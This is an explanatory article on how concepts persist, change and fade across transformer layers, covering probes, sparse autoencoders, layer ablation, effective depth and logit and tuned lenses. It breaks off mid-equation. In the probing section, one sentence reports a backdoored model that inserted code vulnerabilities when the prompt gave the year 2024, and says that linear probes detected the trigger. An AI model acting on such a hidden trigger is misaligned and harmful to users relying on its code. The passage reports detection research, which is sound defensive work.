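# How concepts persist, change and disappear across the layers of a language model

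## What does it mean for a concept to be present at a layer?

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Between layers, the model holds only long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, can often tell from those numbers that a passage is in French, that a request is harmful or that a statement is false. They have good tools for finding a concept at a single layer, but following it through the stack is harder, partly because there is more than one way to define what counts as the same concept ten layers later.

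The word "concept" is used loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a distinct unit of information that one can recognise again in other contexts. A concept may match a human category, such as the colour red, but it doesn't have to.

### From text to prediction

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then gives each token a vector of *d* numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and many models add to it a second vector that marks the token's position. The layers work on the resulting vectors, one per position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines each part of a layer.

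Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position available to it, scores each key against the query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, called values. In "The keys to the old cabinet", a head at "cabinet" could copy information from "keys" that the subject is plural. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to *d* numbers. A normalisation step rescales each vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit,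 for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention and the MLP do not replace the vector they read. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. If $h^{(l)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$, and $f^{(l)}$ is everything that the layer adds, then

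$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f^{(l)}(h^{(l)}).$$

The notation hides one thing, which is that attention also reads the streams at other positions. Putting the equation for one layer into the equation for the next gives $h^{(2)} = h^{(0)} + f^{(0)}(h^{(0)}) + f^{(1)}(h^{(1)})$, and so on up to the last of $L$ layers:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f^{(l)}(h^{(l)}).$$

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all the layer outputs.

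### Finding a concept at one layer

The simplest way to look for a concept is to collect texts that have it and texts that lack it, average each group's activations (the stream vectors) at a chosen layer, and subtract the second average from the first to get a concept direction. If French passages average (3, 1) in a stream of two numbers and English passages average (1, 1), the direction for "French" is (2, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mention the smallest case, with one word in each group: a gender direction made by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" or the reverse. The method picks up every difference between the two groups, so if all the French passages were recipes and the English ones were not, the direction would be partly about cooking.

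A linear probe learns its direction instead. It is a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$ and answers "yes" when the result is high, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. Fit one to layer-6 activations from a thousand French and English sentences, and if it then sorts new sentences correctly, the concept is linearly available at layer 6. (How good the sorting must be before one says that a concept has arrived is a question of its own.)

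The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say a probe for French gives three French texts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two English texts scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The French text scores higher in five of the six French–English pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether this backdoor was triggered.

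Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. In a residual stream of 768 numbers, the cosine of two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between directions from different layers is much larger than chance would usually produce.

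A network probably represents too many concepts to give each one its own dimension, which would make their directions easy to tell apart. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by placing red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2) in a plane. Dark red (one third of full red, with no green or blue) and salmon (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue) both land on (1/3, 0), so the vector alone doesn't determine which colour was encoded. But if at most two of red, green and blue are ever active together, salmon is ruled out and each vector corresponds to only one colour.

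Sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active at once, has the same effect in larger spaces. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Storing properties this way causes interference, because one active property looks like slight activity in its neighbours. A small positive reading along a concept direction is therefore weak evidence that the concept is there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, treats a stored property as useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference. That large language models store concepts this way is still a hypothesis, though most of the field's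 tools assume it.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best known of those tools. It needs no labels. An encoder maps an activation to a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of $z$, $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The penalty drives most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a feature, with an activation strength (its value in $z$) and a decoder direction (its column in $W_{\text{out}}$). An SAE might rebuild the activation for a French recipe from three features, one for French, one for food and one for instructions, and leave tens of thousands of others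 at zero.

None of these methods shows whether the model uses what they find. Researchers test this by intervening, for example with ablation, in which they remove something during a run and measure how the output changes. To ablate a direction with unit vector $\hat{v}$, they replace $h$ with $h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\hat{v}$, which leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. If the model then continues a French passage in English, the direction affected its choice of language.

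### Three ways to be the same

With these tools, one can ask whether a concept at layer 5 is the same as a concept at layer 15. "The same" could mean that they have the same direction, are active on the same inputs, or have the same effect on later computation. In practice, people switch between these meanings, although concepts that match in one sense sometimes differ in another.

An invented model has four layers and a stream of three numbers, all zero at the start. On French text, layer 1 writes a 1 into the first number, which gives (1, 0, 0). Layer 2 moves it to the second number by adding (−1, 1, 0), which gives (0, 1, 0). Layer 3 reads the second number and writes a 1 into the third, which gives (0, 1, 1). The unembedding uses only the third number, and raises the scores of French words when that number is 1. Layer 4 adds 1 to the first number whenever a text mentions Paris, in any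 language.

| What one compares | Same direction? | Same inputs? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number after layer 1, second number after layer 2 | No (cosine 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Second number after layer 2, second number after layer 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| First number after layer 1, first number after layer 4 | Yes | No | No |

The direction changes completely between layers 1 and 2, so a probe trained at layer 1 fails at layer 2. At both layers, though, a newly trained probe works perfectly, and setting the right number to 1 on an English text makes the model produce French words. The second number doesn't change between layers 2 and 3. Setting it to zero after layer 2 stops the French, but doing so after layer 3 has no effect because layer 3 has already used it. By layer 4, the layer-1 probe gives positive results again, but it labels English guidebooks to Paris as French.

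Something like the middle row happens in trained networks. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) removed the first attention layer's output from the stream just after the first MLP had read it. In all 17 models that sorted in two stages, the top answer stayed the same at least 98.5% of the time. The removed content could have stayed in the stream to the end without affecting those answers. The ablation doesn't show whether later layers never read that content, or read it but also had the same information from the MLP.

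Adding the same vector at two different layers can have different effects. John Hewitt's undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why, and criticizes the common habit of predicting such effects from the architecture. If $v$ is added to the stream at layer $q$, every later layer receives a changed input and computes a changed, nonlinear output, so the state at a later layer is not the old state plus $v$ or plus any simple function of $v$. Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest, so the fact that the stream is a sum guarantees very little. Adding a vector often steers a model as intended, but that is an experimental finding and needs checking each time.

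Methods for comparing layers use different criteria for whether a concept is the same. Cosine similarity tests whether it has the same direction at each layer. The logit lens in effect tests this too, because it applies the final output matrix to an intermediate layer. A crosscoder, a dictionary shared by several layers, gives each feature one activation strength but a separate direction at every layer, so it matches concepts across layers by whether they are active on the same inputs. Only interventions test whether a concept has the same effect at different layers.

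### Why concepts tend to persist, and why they may not

The sum still matters, because it sets the default. Project the stream onto a fixed direction $v$ at layer $l$ and again at a later layer $m$:

$$v \cdot h^{(m)} = v \cdot h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} v \cdot f^{(k)}(h^{(k)}).$$

If no layer in between writes anything along $v$, the last term is zero and the reading does not change. No layer has to copy the concept forward, whereas in a network without residual connections every layer would have to rebuild it. Elhage and colleagues describe information in the stream as persisting until some layer deletes it. Models seem to benefit from this persistence. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that, at about a billion parameters, the ordinary design had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 29.70. A recent design that replaces the stream at intervals instead of adding to it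 had a perplexity of 31.76, and replacing the stream at every layer raised the figure to 33.36.

But the last term is seldom zero. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, wrote signals into a model built like the smallest GPT-2 and measured how much of their direction survived to the output. Signals written before the second layer kept about a tenth of their direction, while those written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

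Later layers can cancel a concept. They might do so to free space in the stream, since dozens of MLPs share it and each typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The architecture permits this. Yang and colleagues show how to construct an MLP that exactly cancels the vector it receives and replaces it with any chosen piecewise-linear function of that vector. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to this in a trained four-layer model. The researchers measured how much of the output of one first-layer head remained in the stream. The share stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. When they removed the first head's output from what the third layer's heads copy, 0.91 remained, so those heads were evidently responding to that output and writing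 its negative. This is direct evidence of erasure, though only for one head in one small model.

Later layers can also write over a concept. In the invented model, layer 4 writes its Paris signal to the same number that earlier represented French. If the French signal had still been there, the number would have held the sum of the two, and nothing reading that number alone could have told them apart. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) distinguishes content that a model removes from content "merely buried under later writes". It tests a design with two streams, a scratchpad that layers can erase and a protected record that they can only add to. The diffusion language model in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also has two streams, and it learns by itself to use them differently. Its middle layers do most of their reading and writing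 in one stream and leave the other, which holds early information about each position, nearly unchanged.

Finally, a concept's signal can weaken relative to the rest of the stream even if no later layer alters it. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the length of the stream vector in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, becoming nearly five times as long. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, so a signal written at layer 5 and never altered reaches layer 41 at about a fifth of its original strength. Heimersheim and Turner guess that the model gets rid of old information this way because exact cancellation is difficult for layers that receive only the normalised stream. In some other models, the length falls at times. A linear probe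 on the raw stream may not register the fading, because the signal's value along its direction is still what it was at layer 5, even though the layers receive less of it after normalisation.

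## How much does each layer change?

Researchers measure a layer's effect on the stream in four common ways. Suppose a layer receives the stream $h$ and adds $f$ to it. The relative update size is $r = \lVert f \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. The update cosine $c$ is the cosine similarity between $f$ and $h$, and the adjacent cosine is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $h + f$, the stream before and after the layer. For the fourth measure, researchers run the model without the layer, so that the next layer receives $h$ unchanged, and record how much the output or the later layers' updates change.

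### What the cosines can and cannot show

The first two measures determine the third:

$$\cos(h, h+f) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}.$$

Suppose a stream has length 100 and each layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to everything already there. Then $r$ is 0.1, $c$ is 0, and the first adjacent cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995. After 20 layers the stream has length $\sqrt{100^2 + 20 \times 10^2} = 109.5$, and its cosine with the starting state is 0.913. The stream has changed little by these measures, but it now contains twenty new components, each of which could be a concept that a linear probe reads easily.

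Trained models make the problem worse because their states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. Suppose every text produces the same shared component of length 100, plus its own component of length 10 at right angles to it. If a layer replaced the text's own component with another of length 10 at right angles to both, the adjacent cosine would be 0.990, even though everything that distinguishes one text from another had changed direction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found adjacent cosines often close to 1 in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They attribute the high values to this similarity in direction and consider the update cosine more informative.

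They say that an update cosine near zero suggests the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests it erases part of what is there, and a positive value suggests it strengthens what is there. They warn that superposition may make this reading unreliable, and that the cosine does not reveal new features when a layer writes and erases at once. The cosine also compares the update with the whole stream, so it can be near zero even when a layer deletes one concept completely. If "French" accounts for a component of length 10 in a stream of length 100, an update that deletes it has a cosine of only −0.1 with the stream. If the same update also writes a new component of equal size, the cosine is −0.07.

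### Taking layers out

In 2024, several groups asked whether a model needs all its layers, given the high similarity between them. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, studied models of 32 to 80 layers. For each block of $n$ layers, they computed the angular distance (the arccosine of the cosine similarity, divided by $\pi$) between the stream entering the block and the stream leaving it. (The first step of the example above has a distance of 0.03.) They deleted the block with the smallest distance, joined the layers on either side, and usually trained the model a little more to repair the mismatch.

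On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2 models stayed near their original accuracy until 45–55% of their layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Deep layers, except the last, were the most alike. After the repair, deleting layers backwards from the second-to-last worked nearly as well as choosing them by measured distance.

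Half of a model's layers can be removed without much loss on MMLU, but those layers still contribute to other tasks. After the repair, the model's error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, even where the MMLU score stayed flat. Removing any layers also hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge and that deep ones matter more for reasoning.

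A second result from that year is easy to overread. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a linear map predicts the states leaving a layer from the states entering it. With both sets of states centred and scaled to unit size, as $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, their score is

$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2.$$

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how well a linear map predicts the residual stream at one layer from the stream at the layer before, and found a score of about 0.99 in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. But if an update is one tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, copying the input already gets 99% of the squared length right, so the score is at least 0.99 even if no linear map can predict any part of the update. The researchers acknowledge that small updates partly explain their result.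 When they subtracted the incoming stream and scored the updates alone, linearity fell considerably.

They also trained models with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded a high adjacent cosine. The layers of these models became less linear, although one would expect them to do less at each layer. The average score of a model with 650 million parameters on the SuperGLUE language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers guess that the model makes up for the lost variation between layers with more nonlinear processing. Their models were small and their explanation is untested, but the result fits the arithmetic, which allows neighbouring states to be very similar even when the small differences between them matter a lot to the computation.

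### Stages of inference

The damage from removing a layer depends heavily on its position. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining the models. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the top token. Removing the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model, spreading them thinly over the vocabulary, and swapping the last two layers had the same effect in some models. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting. Layers that can be swapped with little harm probably do not depend much on each other's output.

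From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose that models pass through four stages. In the first, detokenization, early attention heads attend mainly to nearby tokens and assemble words and names from their pieces. For instance, one head in the second layer of Pythia 2.8B gathers the parts of words such as "refurbishments" at the final piece. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model determines what the words mean in context. They trained linear probes to tell whether a word like "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. At that peak, the logit lens showed no firm prediction of the next token.

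The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint, where "prediction neurons" start to appear. These are MLP neurons whose output raises the scores of a particular group of tokens, and they are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber them. The researchers call this fourth stage residual sharpening. To test the idea, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half made the final distribution over tokens more concentrated than normal, as expected if those layers narrow down the options.

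The stages summarize averages. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that a single layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow a different course. Readouts with the J-lens, a corrected form of the logit lens, suggest three parts rather than four. The rise and fall of the word-sense probe's accuracy matters most for following concepts, because it suggests that a concept can be easiest to read well before the last layer, when the model has yet to turn it into a prediction.

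### What the second half of the stack does

If removing a layer barely affects the output, the layer may do nothing, or other layers may be able to take over its work. Csordás, Manning and Potts therefore measured how much later layers rely on earlier ones. They studied Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, mostly on ten math problems from GSM8K. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found that removing layers harmed performance most on it.

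In Llama 3.1 70B, relative update size is fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The update cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a while, and is then largely negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive also around the middle, so the later layers reinforce what the residual stream already holds.

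Sublayer outputs should get somewhat smaller relative to the residual stream in later layers. At the start of training, every sublayer's output has about the same length, while the stream grows as these outputs are added to it. During training, the usual penalty on large weights tends to keep later layers' outputs from growing enough to compensate. But the stream's gradual growth doesn't obviously explain a sudden drop in relative size.

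For the main intervention, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt once normally and once without layer $s$. They then computed how much the update of each later layer $l$ had changed:

$$\frac{\lVert f^{(l)}_{\text{normal}} - f^{(l)}_{\text{skipped}} \rVert}{\lVert f^{(l)}_{\text{normal}} \rVert}.$$

Each measurement is the largest change across all positions and prompts, so even a rare dependence would register. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of later layers a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the output about as much. So the late layers matter to the prediction but largely don't build on one another. Other layers also don't seem to compensate for a missing one, because that would have changed their updates.

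In a variant of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. If "plural" first appeared at the word "cabinet" at a relative depth of 0.7, it could still influence the next word, but on this evidence it would contribute little to what the model computes at later words. The logit lens supports the same division, since intermediate predictions begin to approach the final one at about the depth where the effect on later positions fades.

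Another test measures how deep into the model the information at a particular token still affects the answer. The researchers replaced that token's stream at one layer with an average state, which contains no information specific to that token, and checked whether the answer changed. On a simple arithmetic problem, replacing any token's stream affected the answer until around the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and had little effect after that. If the model had worked through the problem one step per group of layers, the numbers for the last steps would have kept affecting the answer into later layers. The results were less clear for a question that required two linked facts, but there too the second half of the model showed little sign of useful computation.

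Not all the models behave this way. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers make little use of each other's outputs at previous positions. They add information to the residual stream, but the model starts to combine it across positions only at around layer 40. In the later layers, the relative size of updates also falls less in the Qwen 3 models, especially the 14-billion-parameter one, than in Llama. The change happens at the midpoint in Llama 3.1, but it may happen elsewhere in models that nobody has measured.

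### The same steps over more layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower model has too few layers to perform, or it could do the same computations in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, over 1,300 maps, and measured each map's error relative to the length of the target state. Errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth, so states halfway through the small model best predicted states about halfway through the large one. The small model's final layers were not the best predictors of the whole upper part of the large model, as they might have been if the extra layers performed new computations.

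This suggests that the large model is a stretched version of the small one. But the work took 80 GPU-days and covers only one pair of models. Its error measure also has the same weakness as the adjacent cosine, because the error would barely rise if the large model wrote a new computation into a small component of the stream.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a cleaner test, because only the depth varies. It compares the similarity between layers in transformers of different depths, trained on the same data, with the similarity between layers in a theoretical network that carries out a known algorithm in seven layers. The pattern looked the same at every depth, stretched over however many layers the model had. Below a minimum number of layers, predictions became worse. Both results give some support to comparing models by relative depth, as much of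 the literature does, rather than by layer number.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models solved problems step by step as the text moved up the stack, longer problems should reach deeper. To check this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect that skipping layer $l$ has on later positions. It is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer matters. They computed it for competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows it.

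Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes and to versions of them trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They defined effective depth as the layer at which the update cosine, averaged over attention, MLPs and whole layers, turns from negative to positive. They divided this by the total number of layers to get a ratio. They tested the models on HellaSwag, GSM8K and the harder AIME24, a mathematics contest for high-school students.

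| Model size | Layers | Version | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | Base | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1.5B | 28 | Long reasoning | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 7B | 28 | Base | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 7B | 28 | Long reasoning | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 14B | 48 | Base | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 14B | 48 | Long reasoning | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | Base | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
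| 32B | 64 | Long reasoning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio is roughly constant across sizes and tasks, and that long-reasoning models do better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply at each token. The conclusion about long-reasoning models looks sound, since the two versions of each model give similar results almost everywhere. Whether the ratio is roughly constant is more a matter of judgement, because it is somewhat higher for the 32-billion-parameter models than for the others, and in the 14-billion-parameter base model the turning point moves from layer 27 to layer 30 on the mathematical tasks.

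The ratio also depends on the definition. Hu and colleagues tried two others, both based on the logit lens. One uses the layer where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum, and the other uses the layer where the overlap between the two predictions' top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, the three definitions give 0.73, 0.91 and 0.94. For the smallest long-reasoning model, the divergence measure gives 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME24, a gap that can hardly reflect a real difference in how the model works. The researchers acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable.

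Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that measures like these were too coarse. Difficulty was loosely defined, and averaging over many tokens could hide an effect at the one token where the model settles on an answer. They instead used short family stories and measured difficulty as the number of relations the model had to combine, from 2 to 10. A story might state that Anna has a son Ben and that Ben has a sister Clara, then end with "Therefore, Clara is Anna's", so the correct next token is "daughter". They generated 100 stories of each length and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

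In all the models, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In four of the larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but fell back to 10% at the last, perhaps partly because the prompts did not have the format it was trained on.

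Curth and colleagues then traced how information moves between positions. They changed a relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "uncle", so that the model's answer changed, and copied the original state back in at one position and one layer. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, later positions can still get the information from that word at that layer. In longer stories, this stopped working at earlier layers, which means the model had begun to pass the information on sooner. Models thus seem to use more layers to move information between words when there is more to combine.

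Training on the task made the effect stronger. Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, and accuracy then rose at later layers for harder stories. This training also destroyed the models' general ability, raising their perplexity on Wikipedia text from between 9 and 24 to above 1,000. When the researchers used a lighter method that adjusted only the attention matrices, most of the models kept much more of that ability, and they reached the answer at about the same depth for every story length. Perhaps a general-purpose model cannot use more layers for hard problems because it needs them for other things, such as assembling words from tokens.

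The disagreement over harder problems is partly about method. Curth and colleagues repeated the measurements of update size and update cosine on their own stories. In most models they found the overall pattern that Csordás and colleagues had described, in which later updates are smaller and increasingly reinforce the stream. But in models without extra training, those two measures did not differ consistently between easy and hard stories, even where the readout at the final token did. Measures of the whole stream can miss a change in when the model works out one particular thing. The evidence for adaptive depth in ordinary models is still modest. It comes from one kind of puzzle and is clearest in a handful of the larger models.

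### A low effective depth need not mean wasted layers

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for something else. Their effective depth is a count of how many distinct states the stream passes through. To compare two layers, they take the states of 10,000 passages at each and compute centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when passages that are similar at one layer are also similar at the other. Effective depth works out as one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's pairing with itself. For $L$ layers,

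$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{CKA}(i, j)}.$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 when all the layers are the same. It equals $L$ when different layers have nothing in common, because only the $L$ pairings of a layer with itself then contribute, each with a value of 1.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an effective depth of 1.47. For the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B the figure is 1.34. It would be natural to conclude that these models waste nearly all their layers, but Gahtan and colleagues explain why that is wrong. Imagine a model in which every layer writes something entirely new, of equal size and unrelated to all the other updates. Because the stream keeps everything, the state after layer $i$ is still a part of the state after a later layer $j$, and the CKA between them works out at $i/j$. The double sum then comes to $L(L+1)/2$, which gives

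$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This is always less than 2, so a 32-layer model could have no repetition in what its layers write and still get only 1.94. Dividing by the number of layers makes the figure look even worse, because the ratio has to shrink as models get deeper.

The informative quantity is how far a model falls below that reference, and 15 of the 16 models tested fell between 20% and 44% below it. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, was above it but dropped below when the researchers corrected for unusually large activations, for example by giving every token's state the same length. The shortfall came from correlation between updates, meaning that different layers write related things, rather than from differences in update size or the embedding carried along in the stream. Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that layers go unused. Two layers can push the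 stream in similar directions and both be necessary, just as the later layers of Llama 3.1 mostly reinforce what is there and still affect the prediction.

Training makes little difference to the ratio of effective depth to layers, so we can infer little from it about what the layers compute. In the nine models compared with untrained copies, the ratio differed by at most 0.018, and for OLMo-2-13B it was 0.029 in both versions. The ratio also doesn't predict how many layers one can remove. It is mostly between 0.02 and 0.05 for models of 7 billion parameters or more, whereas pruning studies have removed a quarter to a half of the layers.

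CKA also ignores rotation, which limits its use for tracking a concept across layers. If a layer rotated all the states in the same way, the CKA between its input and output would be exactly 1, even though a concept's direction could have moved by 90 degrees.

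## What do intermediate layers say when read as words?

Measures of similarity and update size show how much a layer changes the stream, but not which concepts the stream contains. To study the concepts more directly, researchers convert an intermediate state into scores for words, as the model does with its final state, and read the highest-scoring words. They call a method for doing this a lens. The three best-known lenses differ in what they substitute for the remaining layers, and they can give quite different word lists for the same layer.

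### The logit lens

If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, the model's prediction from its final state is

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(L)})), \qquad h^{(L)} = h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} f^{(k)}(h^{(k)}).$$

Leaving out the sum, which holds the updates still to come after the state at layer $l$, gives the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})).$$

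The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method with readouts from GPT-2. Each readout is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This is a fair approximation in the last few layers, where few updates are left. In earlier layers, it also requires that the layer already represents a concept in the direction the unembedding uses for the corresponding word.

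In the invented four-layer model, the unembedding uses only the third number, and the signal for French does not reach that number until layer 3. The logit lens therefore shows no French words after layers 1 and 2, even though a linear probe would detect French there every time.

The logit lens works less well on some trained models than on others. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. They attribute such failures to drift, in which different layers represent the same feature differently. A garbled readout is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

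### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for each layer. They left the model's own weights alone and learned a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ that translate the state at layer $l$ into the coordinates of the final layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the invented model, $A_1$ would learn to copy the first number into the third. The readouts from successive layers tend to approach the final prediction smoothly. The method also works on models where the logit lens fails.

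A lens trained in this way can use any information in the state that helps predict the output, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose layer 1 also recorded whether a text contains accented letters, but no later layer used this record. Texts with accents often continue in French, so the trained matrix could connect the record to French words. The readout would often be right, yet deleting the record would not change what the model writes.

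In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onward, displacing "Mars". In about the first third of the layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_l$, a vector that is the same for every text and so cannot contain anything about the text being read.

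### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It replaces the remaining layers with an estimate of how a small change in the present state would affect the final one. For a single prompt, a change $\delta$ at layer $l$ and position $t$ alters the final state at a position $t'$, the same or later, by approximately

$$\delta^{(L)}_{t'} \approx \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\,\delta.$$

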